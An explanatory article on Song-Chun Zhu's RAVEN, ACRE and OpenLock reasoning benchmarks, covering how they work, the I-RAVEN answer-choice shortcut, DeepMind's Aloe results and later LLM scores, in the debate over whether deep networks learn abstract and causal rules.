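# RAVEN, ACRE and OpenLock: Song-Chun Zhu's tests of abstract and causal reasoning

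## Zhu's case against deep learning and the three tests behind it

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers around Song-Chun Zhu at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published RAVEN, ACRE and OpenLock, three tests of reasoning for artificial intelligence (AI). OpenLock (2018) is a virtual escape room in which the player must work out which levers open a door. RAVEN (2019) is a large collection of picture puzzles like those in IQ tests. In ACRE (2021), the test-taker sees a few trials with a machine that sometimes lights up and must work out what will light it next. Zhu and his co-authors took the results as evidence that AI built in the dominant way picks up statistical regularities but misses the abstractions that people form from very little data. Other researchers agreed that the tested systems had failed, but doubted that the failure was strong evidence about systems of other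 designs.

Zhu works on computer vision and led UCLA's Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning, and Autonomy. In 2020 he moved to Peking University, and he now also heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Mark Edmonds led the work on OpenLock, with the UCLA psychologist Hongjing Lu among the co-authors. Chi Zhang led both RAVEN and ACRE, and Yixin Zhu worked on all three. Song-Chun Zhu's dissent from deep learning predates the tests. According to *‘I have to do it’*, a VnExpress profile, he turned to agents that reason from minimal data around the time ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, was on the rise. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won the ImageNet competition and set off the boom in deep learning. Zhu wrote to his mentor, the mathematician David Mumford, that big data "exploded" just when he had turned away from it.

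A deep network is a neural network with many layers that learns from examples, without hand-written rules. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error from rewards, without being shown correct answers. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained on vast amounts of text that answers in words, and some LLMs also take images. A neuro-symbolic model uses a neural network to identify what is in a scene and an explicit reasoning program to work out the answer.

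Covariation means that two things occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Roosters crow around sunrise, but silencing them would not stop the sun from rising. Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a new task, positive if it helps and negative if it hinders. A learner that has stored only which sights covary with which outcomes should transfer poorly to a task where the sights change.

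### The 2020 essay

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) made the case most fully in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, which appeared that April. Its twelve authors include Yixin Zhu (first), Song-Chun Zhu (last), Edmonds, Zhang and the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They write that deep learning follows a paradigm of "big data for small tasks", in which a massive dataset goes into training a classifier for one narrow job. A person making tea, by contrast, uses a single visual system to find the kettle, grasp it, pour and so on. They therefore call for "small data for big tasks": one system with enough common sense to solve a wide range of problems after little training. Song-Chun Zhu also describes this shift, with the same slogan, in *AI*, his own booklet for newcomers to the field.

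Common sense would have to supply what the pixels leave out. People infer things they can't see, which goes beyond David Marr's classic definition of vision as finding out what is where. Someone who sees a ketchup bottle standing on its cap understands that a person put it that way so that gravity would help, and someone who sees a dog apparently floating in mid-air infers a glass table underneath. Zhu and his co-authors call such unseen factors "dark", a term borrowed from cosmology. Darkness is a matter of degree. A face is easy to recognise by its looks, a chair is harder because chairs look so different from one another, and the water inside a closed kettle does not appear in the picture at all.

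They sort the dark factors into five domains. Functionality is what an object or a room allows people to do. Physics is the everyday sense of what will stand, topple or spill. Intent is the goals behind what people do. Utility is what people prefer, which an observer can often infer from their choices. For example, one of the group's systems used observations of people choosing chairs to estimate which pressures on the body they find comfortable. Causality is about which actions change the state of things, such as whether a cup is full or a door is locked.

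Zhu and his co-authors consider causality the foundation of the other four, arguing that they depend on it. Reading someone's intent requires reasoning about what caused their behaviour, and using a tool requires foreseeing the effects of using it. They describe intuitive physics as causality applied to the material world. They also cite experiments in which people seem to see causes almost as directly as colours. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed viewers a ball that stops on touching a second one, which immediately moves off at the same speed. Viewers see the first ball launch the second, even when they know that both are only patches on a screen, but a short delay between the two movements destroys the impression. In a later experiment, long exposure to such launches made people less likely to see launches afterwards, but only at the same spot on the retina. Visual scientists take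 such local fatigue as a sign of early processing in the visual system.

An older school of psychology held that people learn about causes by association, gradually building up expectations from things that occur together. Zhu and his co-authors side with later work, which holds that people weigh hypotheses against evidence and learn an abstract causal structure, a pattern of what depends on what that holds whatever the parts look like. They argue, in effect, that deep networks can learn only by association. A network that maps an image directly to an action, they say, represents the task only implicitly, "baked" into its weights. They expect explicit causal knowledge to transfer and to need fewer examples because it would still hold after an object had changed its colour, shape or position.

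Zhu and colleagues criticize causal Bayesian networks, the standard formal diagrams of cause and effect, because the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with the number of variables, which soon makes the method unworkable. They want learners that loosen the formalism, keep an explicit causal structure and keep correcting it by acting on the world. They are not calling for hand-written logic, and they add that their positions "are not intended to serve as the solution" for the field.

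### The case for general networks

The opposing position accepts most of the failures but holds that a general network can learn the abstractions if it gets its input in a suitable form and trains on a suitable objective, so a poor score may be due to the particular model. Ding, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made this case in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020). They begin with a weakness of neuro-symbolic models such as NS-DR, which answers questions about videos of colliding objects in a test named CLEVRER. Its designers wrote the logic of that test into its program. To use NS-DR on CATER, where the task is to track objects hidden under others, someone would have to rewrite the whole symbolic part. Part of its success on CLEVRER therefore comes from the programmers' own understanding of the task.

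Their alternative, Aloe, uses one network to split every frame of a video into objects, without human labels, and turn each object into a list of numbers. A second network then uses self-attention to compare every object with every other object in all the frames and with the words of the question, and learns which comparisons matter. During training, the system also hides some objects and the network has to fill them in from the rest, which pushes it to learn how things move and interact. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which uses Aloe for its own experiments, describes the result as reasoning that emerges from attention, without a symbolic program or a ready-made causal graph.

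On CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without the cylinder, the full Aloe system got 75.6% right, compared with 46.5% for the best neuro-symbolic rival.

| Version of Aloe | Correct on counterfactual questions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.6% |
| Without the fill-in training | 68.7% |
| Image patches in place of objects | 32.4% |
| Ordinary layers in place of self-attention | 9.9% |

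All four versions are deep networks that learn from examples. Researchers who had tested only the version with image patches would have found that it did worse than the neuro-symbolic system, and might well have concluded that deep learning cannot handle counterfactuals.

This answers the essay only in part. Ding and colleagues chose to divide the world into objects, which is itself a piece of structure, and they grant that the system needs such "soft biases". Aloe matched the earlier best results on CLEVRER with 40% less training data, but it still has to be trained from scratch on many examples for each test, so it doesn't learn from small data in the essay's sense. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the two camps' slogans suggest. One side wants the causal structure itself to be explicit in the machine, while the other would supply a format and a training objective and let the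 network find the structure.

### What is in dispute in each test

The essay bases its main conclusion about machines on OpenLock. People who had solved one room did better in the next, where the levers looked different but the hidden causal structure was the same, while RL agents generally did not. From this Zhu and colleagues infer that systems under current machine learning paradigms "cannot learn a proper abstract encoding" of their environment. That is a broad claim to base on a handful of algorithms, and the essay's own chart shows positive transfer for one of them, A2C. The human players also had years of practice with switches and knobs, which the essay notes work in much the same way everywhere, whereas the agents had only the rooms. The dispute is over whether the failure to transfer comes from learning by reward itself or from these particular agents and their limited experience.

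RAVEN has a different purpose, which the essay describes as measuring the limits of an intelligent system. It builds on Raven's matrices, an IQ test that asks people to pick the missing picture in a 3-by-3 grid that follows hidden rules. Psychologists regard that test as a good gauge of abstract reasoning, and it gives no verbal hint about where to look. Most earlier networks did little better than guessing on RAVEN. Adding a module that reasons over the structure of the picture helped, which the essay presents as evidence in favour of structure. But the essay also reports further gains from teaching a model to contrast the candidate answers with one another, which changes the model and its training objective but needs no program of rules. So it is open whether a network must have the form of the rules built in before it can find them. Even when scores rise, it is also unclear whether a network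 that picks the right picture has found the rule.

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) came a year after the essay and extends the case to causal induction, which means working out what causes what from a few observations. The idea came from experiments in which toddlers watch a machine light up for certain objects ("blickets") and have to say which ones are responsible. Zhang and colleagues thought that earlier video tests relied too heavily on covariation, since a learner can get far by associating collisions with movements. ACRE includes questions on which covariation gives the wrong answer, and the deep networks tended to follow it anyway. But the neuro-symbolic models, which have causal assumptions built in, also did poorly on one class of question. That result makes it harder to claim simply that built-in structure is the cure, and Zhang and colleagues say that both kinds of model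 fall short. Aloe later reached 94% on the test, against 67% for the best of the neuro-symbolic models. The camps can still argue about whether a network that has practised on many such puzzles has the ability that a toddler shows after a few trials.

### From deep networks to language models

Since then the argument has stayed much the same, but its target has shifted to LLMs. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) cites RAVEN and ACRE among the tests of abstract reasoning on which LLMs of the day were "still far from ideal", and *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism using OpenLock. Song-Chun Zhu has also made the general argument in public. In a January 2025 interview, summarised in English in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he urged China to explore "small data" and models of human cognition alongside the American approach of using ever more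 data and computing power. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that an LLM is in essence a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or a grasp of causes. The text of the speech appeared as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), or "Song-Chun Zhu's 20,000-character speech".

He stated the thesis most strongly that same month, to the journalist Xiao Jing (晓静, 2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (roughly, "China's AI industry should not let 'Musk faith' lead it astray"). He said that an agent's architecture determines which abilities it can form at all, and that no amount of data can take an animal beyond the limits of its cognitive architecture. Xiao Jing contrasts this with the view of the leading American laboratories, which see plenty of room left in better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with images. Xiao Jing also notes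 that each side has interests as well as reasons. Zhu's institute is building a rival system.

In the same interview, Zhu complained that people mistake outward performance for inner intelligence when a model scores high on some set of questions. That is a fair warning against declaring general intelligence on the basis of one exam. But it makes the older argument somewhat harder to defend, because that argument also relied on scores. If low scores on RAVEN or ACRE were evidence that deep networks lack abstraction, high scores on the same tests must be some evidence that they have it, unless someone can show that the network used a shortcut.

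## RAVEN: do networks find the rule in a picture puzzle?

John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed Raven's matrices in 1936. The picture at the bottom right of the grid is missing, and RAVEN offers eight choices for it. Suppose the top row has one, two and three grey triangles, the middle row has two, three and four grey squares, and the bottom row has three grey circles, four grey circles and a blank. The number of shapes rises by one along each row while the colour stays fixed, so the answer is five grey circles.

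One row is often not enough to settle the rule. One, two, three also fits "add the first two numbers to get the third", and only the middle row excludes addition, because two and three do not make four. In an example from *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the second row has two, three and five circles, so the rule is addition instead.

Zhu's group considered such puzzles harder than answering questions about images, partly because a matrix has no verbal hints. The solver also has to work out which object in one picture corresponds to which in the next, a step that separates stronger from weaker human test-takers, and keep several pictures in short-term memory. Several rules may also apply at once.

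### How RAVEN makes its puzzles

Raven's original test has 60 questions, far too few to train a deep network, so Zhu's group wrote a program that generates puzzles from a grammar. The grammar builds pictures out of layouts and the objects that fill them, much as English grammar builds sentences out of phrases and words. The program uses the grammar to produce an exact description of each picture's structure, and a rendering engine turns that description into an image. Researchers can also use the description to train a network or to check what it has learned.

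RAVEN puzzles come in seven layouts: a single object, a 2-by-2 grid, a 3-by-3 grid, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, one object inside another, and a small grid inside an object. The rules govern five attributes: number, position, shape, size and colour. As Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) explain in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, each rule is one of four kinds. An attribute can stay constant along the row, rise or fall in steps, follow addition or subtraction, or take the same three values in every row in a different order. A RAVEN puzzle combines 6.29 rules on average, compared with 1.37 in PGM, an earlier and much larger collection of computer-made matrices. RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 for each layout, and 42,000 are for training.

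### Early scores and the contrast model

People got 84.4% of the puzzles right, while guessing among the eight choices gives 12.5%. WReN, a network designed to compare the pictures of a matrix in pairs, got 14.7%. But ResNet, a standard image-recognition network with no component designed to handle relations, got 53.4%, so the near-guessing scores in the 2020 essay came from particular network designs.

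The group then added a module that organises a network's computation according to the structural description of the puzzle. It raised ResNet's score to 59.6%, still about 25 points below people's. The group called the improvement notable, but the module added only 0.3 to 2.4 points to the other three networks' scores, according to figures that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected.

A much larger jump came from a different idea. Psychologists have found that people learn a concept better when they compare it with near misses. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, built this into a network named CoPINet. It places each of the eight choices in the blank and computes a list of numbers, or features, for each completed grid. It then summarises what the eight grids have in common and subtracts that summary from each:

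contrast for choice *a* = features of *a* − summary of the features of all eight choices

CoPINet keeps only what sets each choice apart. Its training objective adds a further contrast by raising the score of the right choice and lowering the scores of the wrong ones. A separate branch of the network estimates which rule applies to each attribute. CoPINet needs the right answers for training but no structural descriptions, and it reached 91.4% accuracy, above the human score.

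Zhang and colleagues then removed the network's parts one at a time. The network still scored 90.0% without the branch that estimates rules, 86.2% after they also removed the contrastive objective, and 20.8% after they removed the subtraction step as well. They concluded that explicit contrast is arguably crucial to reasoning in machines, as in people. They also called the competition with people "inherently unfair", since the people had not practised on thousands of puzzles.

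### Solving the puzzles from the choices alone

Hu and colleagues, at Beihang University in Beijing, found a simpler explanation for the jump. RAVEN's program makes each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer. In the puzzle with the grey circles, the wrong choices might include five black circles, five grey squares and four grey circles. Most of the choices are grey, most show circles and most show five shapes. Anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute gets the right answer, five grey circles, without looking at the grid.

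To find out whether networks could exploit this, Hu and colleagues trained two of them on the eight choices without the grid. One of them, CoPINet, scored 94.2%, slightly better than with the whole puzzle. Hu and colleagues then generated new choices for every puzzle by altering three attributes of the right answer. They copied the answer with the first attribute changed, copied both versions with the second changed, and copied all four with the third changed. Each of the three attributes then has one value in four choices and another value in the other four, so no choice is more typical than the rest. They named the corrected collection I-RAVEN.

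| Network and what it received | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, whole puzzle | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ResNet with structural module, whole puzzle | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| ResNet, choices only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet, choices only | 94.2% | 14.2% |

Both improvements that Zhu's group had reported shrink or disappear. The structural module's six-point gain becomes a tenth of a point, and CoPINet loses half its score. CoPINet's design suits the shortcut, because a summary of what the eight choices have in common is close to a description of the most typical one. On PGM, a network that received only the choices got just 22.4%, and the subtraction step added about 9 points, compared with about 65 on RAVEN.

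Because of this flaw, CoPINet's score above the human level was no evidence that a network had learned to reason, and the structural module's gain was no evidence that networks need explicit structure. Zhu's group took the problem seriously. In the ACRE paper, Zhang and colleagues mention "potential cheating" in abstract reasoning tests and say they designed their own questions to avoid it.

### A network that does use the grid

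Scores on I-RAVEN soon rose. Hu and colleagues' own network, which compares the pattern in the completed bottom row with the pattern in the rows above, got 60.8%. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, then reached 95.0% with SCL, a deep network that has no hand-written rules and trains only on right answers.

SCL is a chain of small networks. One kind picks out objects, another extracts attributes from each object, and a third looks for relations among the nine values of an attribute across the grid. The same relation network processes every attribute, so it can't learn "the colour gets darker" separately from "the shapes get bigger", and training pushes it towards a general notion of steady change. When Wu and colleagues gave each attribute its own relation network, SCL learned nothing.

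Three further results suggest that SCL finds rules. With the grid hidden, its accuracy fell to 12.2% on the original RAVEN, so it was not relying on the choices. SCL scores each completed grid separately, which leaves it little chance to notice which choice is typical. Wu and colleagues also found that a linear formula could recover objects' attributes from the network's internal numbers, with 99.4% accuracy for the single-object layout and about 80% for the 3-by-3 grid. Finally, they kept certain pairs of rule and attribute out of training. For example, a network might train on colours that stay constant and sizes that increase, and then be tested on colours that change in steps. SCL averaged 90.0% on nine such unseen pairs, compared with 34.7% for CoPINet.

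This is good evidence that a deep network can learn RAVEN's rules from examples. But SCL's designers knew that the puzzles consist of objects, attributes and relations, and they structured the network to match. They did not specify which attributes or relations exist. SCL is much like Aloe, the object-based video network, in that people supply the format and the network learns the content through training. SCL also needed 42,000 practice puzzles, so it does not show that networks can learn such rules from little data.

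### New layouts and new rules

Zhu's group replied with a neuro-symbolic model, PrAE, and a harder test. In *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained every system on the 2-by-2 grid alone and tested it on all seven layouts. In PrAE, a neural network estimates the probable shape, size and colour of each object. A program then calculates which rule best explains the puzzle's eight pictures, uses that rule to describe the missing picture, and picks the closest choice. PrAE solved 77.0% of the I-RAVEN puzzles, Hu and colleagues' network 29.1% and CoPINet 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues inferred that deep models such as the last two learn "visual appearance only".

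PrAE does have an advantage, but the inference is stronger than the evidence supports. On I-RAVEN, Hu and colleagues' network scored only 38.3% on the 2-by-2 grid, the layout on which it had trained, and 37.6% on the single-object layout, which it had never met. Its accuracy fell comparatively little when the layout changed, so its main difficulty was learning the rules at all from 6,000 puzzles. The comparison did not include SCL. PrAE also had a good deal of help, because its designers wrote the possible rules into the program and trained it with the correct rule for each puzzle as well as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal method would discover the rules by itself. PrAE also did poorly on the 3-by-3 grid, scoring 45.6%, because small uncertainties about each of many objects add up.

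Changing the rules is a more severe test of abstraction than changing the layout, and deep networks have done much worse on it. PGM splits its puzzles into training and test sets in several ways, and in most of these splits the test puzzles follow combinations of rules that never occur in training. In the ordinary split, where training and test puzzles are alike, SCL scored 85.6% in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's compilation. Its score fell to 27.0% when certain combinations of rule, object and attribute were absent from training. In another split, no training puzzle had a rule about the colour of shapes. SCL scored 96.9% on new puzzles like those in training, but 12.7%, no better than guessing, on puzzles with such a rule. The success with unseen pairs on I-RAVEN therefore does not extend to PGM.

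*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) still describes many networks as accurate on the rules they saw in training but weak on unseen ones. Małkiński and Mańdziuk have built new variants of I-RAVEN, including A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that exact descriptions of the puzzles' structure let researchers train on some structures and test on others. This is a good use of the descriptions that RAVEN's grammar provides, and it comes closer than an overall score to measuring what Zhu's group wanted to know.

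### Language models on a text version

With the same descriptions, researchers could give RAVEN to LLMs that could not take images. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) turned puzzles with a single shape in each picture into text. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got 69.7% when it was given the eight choices and 41.0% when it had to produce the answer. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the scores to 59.6% and 38.5%.

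Gendron and colleagues count this as poor performance. It is rather impressive in one respect, because they had not trained GPT-4 on RAVEN, whereas CoPINet and SCL had been trained on tens of thousands of its puzzles. People also take the test without such training. But GPT-4 received the puzzles as text, so it did not have to interpret images, and the single-shape layout is the easiest of the seven. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data included about Raven's matrices. The puzzles also came from the original RAVEN, so the typical-choice shortcut may have raised the multiple-choice score. The 41.0% scored without answer choices is more trustworthy, and it is well above what guessing could achieve. All these scores come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

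The same researchers also trained LLaMA2, a small open model, on the text puzzles with one shape in each picture. Its score on new puzzles of that kind rose from 13.5% to 97.7%. It also rose from 7.3% to 55.7% on puzzles with four shapes in each picture, and from zero to 53.6% on puzzles with one shape inside another. The researchers took the lower scores on these two layouts as a failure to generalise, but the gains show that practice with single shapes partly carried over.

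## ACRE: can a network tell a cause from a coincidence?

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket experiments in 2000, using a machine that lights up and makes a noise for certain objects, called blickets. Children watch an experimenter try objects singly or together, then say which ones are blickets and how to start or stop the machine. Because the word "blicket" is made up and the machine is new to them, children have to rely mainly on the few trials they have just seen.

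In the easiest version, one object sets off the machine and another does not, so noticing which object goes with the light is enough. In a harder version, A lights the machine, B does not, and A and B together do. B has been on a lit machine, but A fully accounts for the light, and young children judge correctly that B is not a blicket. Psychologists call this screening-off. In a third version, two objects light the machine together, and then one of them lights it alone. The other object has never been on an unlit machine, but it may have contributed nothing. This is called backward-blocking because the later trial weakens a conclusion the earlier one seemed to support. Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik reported in 2004 that preschoolers can reason this way too.

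### How an ACRE problem works

Zhang and colleagues turned these experiments into 30,000 computer-made picture problems. The objects are cubes, spheres and cylinders in two materials and eight colours, and the machine is a pink platform that glows when it is on. One blicket is enough to turn it on. Each problem has six pictures of trials, followed by four queries. A query shows one or more objects and asks whether the machine would be on or off, or whether the trials leave this undetermined.

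Suppose that the six trials go as follows:

1. A: on
2. B: off
3. A and B: on
4. C and D: on
5. D: off
6. E and F: on

A is a blicket, because it lit the machine by itself (a direct query). C never appeared alone, but it is also a blicket, because either C or D lit the machine in the fourth trial and the fifth trial rules out D (an indirect query). B is not a blicket, because it did nothing by itself and A explains the light in the third trial (screening-off). E is undetermined, because the sixth trial would look the same if F were the only blicket (backward-blocking).

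Half of the queries show a single object, and the other half add objects to a trial in which the machine stayed off. Adding E to D gives "undetermined", but adding both E and F gives "on", because at least one of them must be a blicket.

Counting how often each object appears with a lit machine gives a different picture:

| Object | Trials | Trials with the machine on | Right answer for the object alone |
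|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | on |
| B | 2 | 1 | off |
| C | 1 | 1 | on |
| D | 2 | 1 | off |
| E | 1 | 1 | undetermined |
| F | 1 | 1 | undetermined |

C and E have identical records, so no rule based on these counts can give the right answer for both. To check this across the whole test, Zhang and colleagues built a system that judges objects only by how often they occur with a lit machine. It answered 99.3% of the indirect queries correctly but only 7.2% of the screening-off queries and 1.7% of the backward-blocking ones.

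ACRE's problems come in three equal sets, or splits, each with its own training and test problems. In the standard split, training and test problems are alike. In the compositional split, the test objects have combinations of shape, material and colour that never occur in training. In the systematic split, the machine lights up in three of the six trials in each training problem and in four of the six in each test problem, as in the example above. The same method gives the answer in all three splits.

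### The 2021 results

Guessing gets 33.3% of the queries right. On the standard split, the best of seven pure networks, CNN-BERT, got 43.6%, and the best neuro-symbolic model, NS-Opt, got 66.3%. NS-Opt answered all four queries correctly in 27.0% of the problems, while no pure network did so in more than 3.6%.

| System (standard split) | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
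| Counting system | 88.9% | 99.3% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| CNN-BERT | 52.2% | 44.5% | 42.6% | 32.2% |
| MXGNet | 27.7% | 29.6% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
| NS-Opt | 91.6% | 69.3% | 85.4% | 12.0% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that pure networks tend to reason by covariation. The table supports this only weakly. A network that had learned to count would do very well on the first two types of query and very badly on the others. CNN-BERT was mediocre on all four, so it seems to have learned rather little. The pattern is clearer on the systematic split, where a plain image-recognition network got 87.6% on indirect queries, 11.6% on screening-off and 3.6% on backward-blocking. But a network that answered "on" to almost everything could produce much the same pattern. The image-recognition network scored 37.5% overall on that split, and always answering "on" would score about 37.3% across ACRE.

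NS-Opt first uses an image-recognition network to list the objects in each picture and to tell whether the machine is on. This turns the six trials into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each trial, a column for each object and a last column for the machine. A second program looks for a causal diagram that explains the table. For every column it fits a small function that predicts that column from the others, and it tries to make the prediction errors as small as possible. The diagram must also contain no loops, so that nothing ends up as a cause of itself. If *W* is the grid of numbers giving the strength of each column's influence on each other column, the condition is:

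trace(e^(*W*∘*W*) − *I*) = 0

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *W*∘*W* is *W* with every entry squared, which prevents positive and negative influences from cancelling out. The expression adds up the strengths of all paths that lead from a column back to itself, so it is zero only if no such path exists. To answer a query, the program enters the objects shown and finds the value for the machine, between 0 and 1, that best fits the diagram. It then uses cut-off points to convert this value into "off", "undetermined" or "on".

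NS-Opt did well on direct and screening-off queries but scored below six of the seven pure networks on backward-blocking queries. The correct answer to a backward-blocking query is always "undetermined", so a network that gives this answer too often will do well on these queries and badly on others. The networks' higher scores therefore don't necessarily show insight. MXGNet had the highest backward-blocking score but did slightly worse than guessing overall.

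NS-Opt probably failed because it picks one best-fitting diagram, while backward-blocking requires recognizing that several explanations fit equally well. For E and F there are three: only E is a blicket, only F is, or both are. A program given the machine's rule could list every possible set of blickets, discard those that contradict a trial and answer "undetermined" whenever the remaining sets give different answers. With at most eight objects, it would check at most 256 sets. The failure is therefore evidence against NS-Opt's method, but not much evidence against explicit reasoning in general. Much of the credit for the listing program's success, however, would go to its programmer, as with NS-DR on CLEVRER.

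### Aloe and the problem of seeing objects

The strongest reply to the 2021 results came from Aloe, DeepMind's network that splits a scene into objects and uses attention to compare them. Ding and colleagues gave it the two harder splits of ACRE, using settings from a different test, and got these scores at the first attempt:

| | Compositional split | Systematic split |
|---|---|---|
| Aloe, all queries | 91.8% | 93.9% |
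| NS-Opt, all queries | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| Aloe, backward-blocking | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| NS-Opt, backward-blocking | 13.5% | 16.1% |

Ding and colleagues described the backward-blocking result as "dispelling the notion that neural networks can only find correlation". They are right if finding correlation means counting which objects accompany the light, because the counting system got under 1% on backward-blocking in both splits. Aloe also got 97% to 99% on screening-off. Its one clear weakness was indirect queries in the systematic split, where it got 71.2% and NS-Opt got 88.4%. Ding and colleagues warn that hidden biases in such tests might let a network succeed without the ability being tested. That worry is reasonable after what happened with RAVEN, but the two splits at least make it unlikely that Aloe merely memorised particular objects or a fixed number of lit trials.

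Earlier models tested on ACRE had each used one of Aloe's two main ingredients. CNN-BERT used attention, but on whole pictures, and NS-Opt worked with separate objects. Ding and colleagues infer that a network needs both. The original comparison was also uneven, because NS-Opt's image-recognition part had learned from labelled examples to pick out every object and name its shape, material and colour, while the pure networks had only the raw pictures and the right answers. NS-Opt's lead may therefore come as much from this extra training in recognising objects as from causal reasoning.

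An experiment by Luo, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning*, supports this suspicion. They took a network that had already learned to classify photographs, gave it further practice on one visual task, and then trained it on ACRE. Only the visual task varied:

| Visual task before ACRE | Score on the compositional split |
|---|---|
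| Locating and naming objects in everyday photographs | 83.8% |
| Locating visible objects in computer-made scenes | 81.7% |
| Counting all objects in computer-made scenes | 44.0% |
| Counting the different shapes in computer-made scenes | 41.5% |

After practice at counting objects, the network did about as well as the best pure network of 2021, which got 43.8% on this split. After practice at locating them, it got nearly twice as many queries right, although neither task involves causes. Zhang and colleagues had meant ACRE to be "light in visual recognition and heavy in causal induction", but visual recognition was evidently a large part of the difficulty for a network. Luo and colleagues did not report an ACRE score without the extra visual task, so practice at counting may have done some harm. Even so, the network could clearly learn ACRE's causal reasoning once it had learned to locate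 objects.

Luo and colleagues' network, unlike Aloe, had no separate component for dividing scenes into objects. All the information about a picture had to pass through a few internal slots. When the researchers examined a network that had practised locating objects in computer-made scenes, they found that most of the slots held information about just one or a few objects. They checked this by eye and gave no measurements, but it suggests that a network can learn to divide such scenes into objects through practice at locating them, so people may not need to build in a separate component to do it.

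### Practice on thousands of problems

Zhu's side still has one good argument, which is that networks need far more training than children do. Each split contains 6,000 training problems with four queries each, so a network has 24,000 right answers to learn from. Children in a blicket experiment get a handful of trials and no such training. Aloe can work out which new objects are blickets from six trials, as a child does, but it learned to do this from thousands of similar problems.

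NS-Opt is closer to the child's position in this respect. Its image-recognition part needs training, but its causal part starts afresh with each problem and has only that problem's six trials to work from. Its score of 66.3% is lower than Aloe's but is a more impressive example of learning from small data. The general assumptions that Zhang and colleagues built into it, such as the ban on loops, partly made up for the practice that Aloe had.

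The comparison with children is also imperfect. Like OpenLock's human players, children have everyday experience that the networks lacked. Zhang and colleagues also base their comparison on the developmental experiments, which were easier than ACRE in some ways. Children in those experiments said whether an object was a blicket, but ACRE's test-takers must choose "undetermined" explicitly and answer four queries correctly to solve a problem. The experiments show that young children can make each kind of inference, but not that they would score 90% on ACRE.

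### Language models

Researchers can test the argument about practice with LLMs, because they can give them the problems in words without any training on ACRE. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. GPT-4 answered 64.0% of the queries correctly and got every query right in 28.0% of the problems. These figures are close to NS-Opt's, although GPT-4 did not have to interpret pictures.

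Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for a rule instead of an answer. It had to label every object as a blicket, not a blicket, or undetermined, and an ordinary program used the labels to answer the queries. This raised the score to 78.2%. In the full version, GPT-4 proposed five sets of labels, and the program checked them against the trials and reported the errors in the best set. GPT-4 then tried again, for up to three rounds. The score rose to 82.5%, with 59.0% of the problems completely right. GPT-4 did worse when it applied its own rules without the program, so it was better at finding the causes than at using them consistently.

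This somewhat supports combining a network with explicit reasoning, at least with the models of that time. The results also depended heavily on how the trials were presented. Gendron and colleagues, who tested LLMs on RAVEN in the same year, reported 27.2% on ACRE (worse than guessing) when the trials were described in text and 51.2% when they were given as symbols.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) included a text version of ACRE in a public library of over 100 kinds of puzzle for training LLMs by trial and error, so a high score from a later LLM may reflect practice on ACRE itself. Practice does not guarantee a high score, though. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), Jain and Rappazzo trained a very small model on such puzzles, and it reached only 38% to 43%. We can infer almost nothing from this about models hundreds of times larger.

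The more telling recent results come from blicket experiments in which the test-taker chooses which objects to try. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested adults and six LLMs on a machine with four objects, two of which were causes. Under one rule, either cause turned the machine on, and under the other, both had to be present. Test-takers had to identify the causes and the rule from 32 hypotheses, since there were 16 possible sets of causes and two rules.

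| | Either cause is enough | Both causes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

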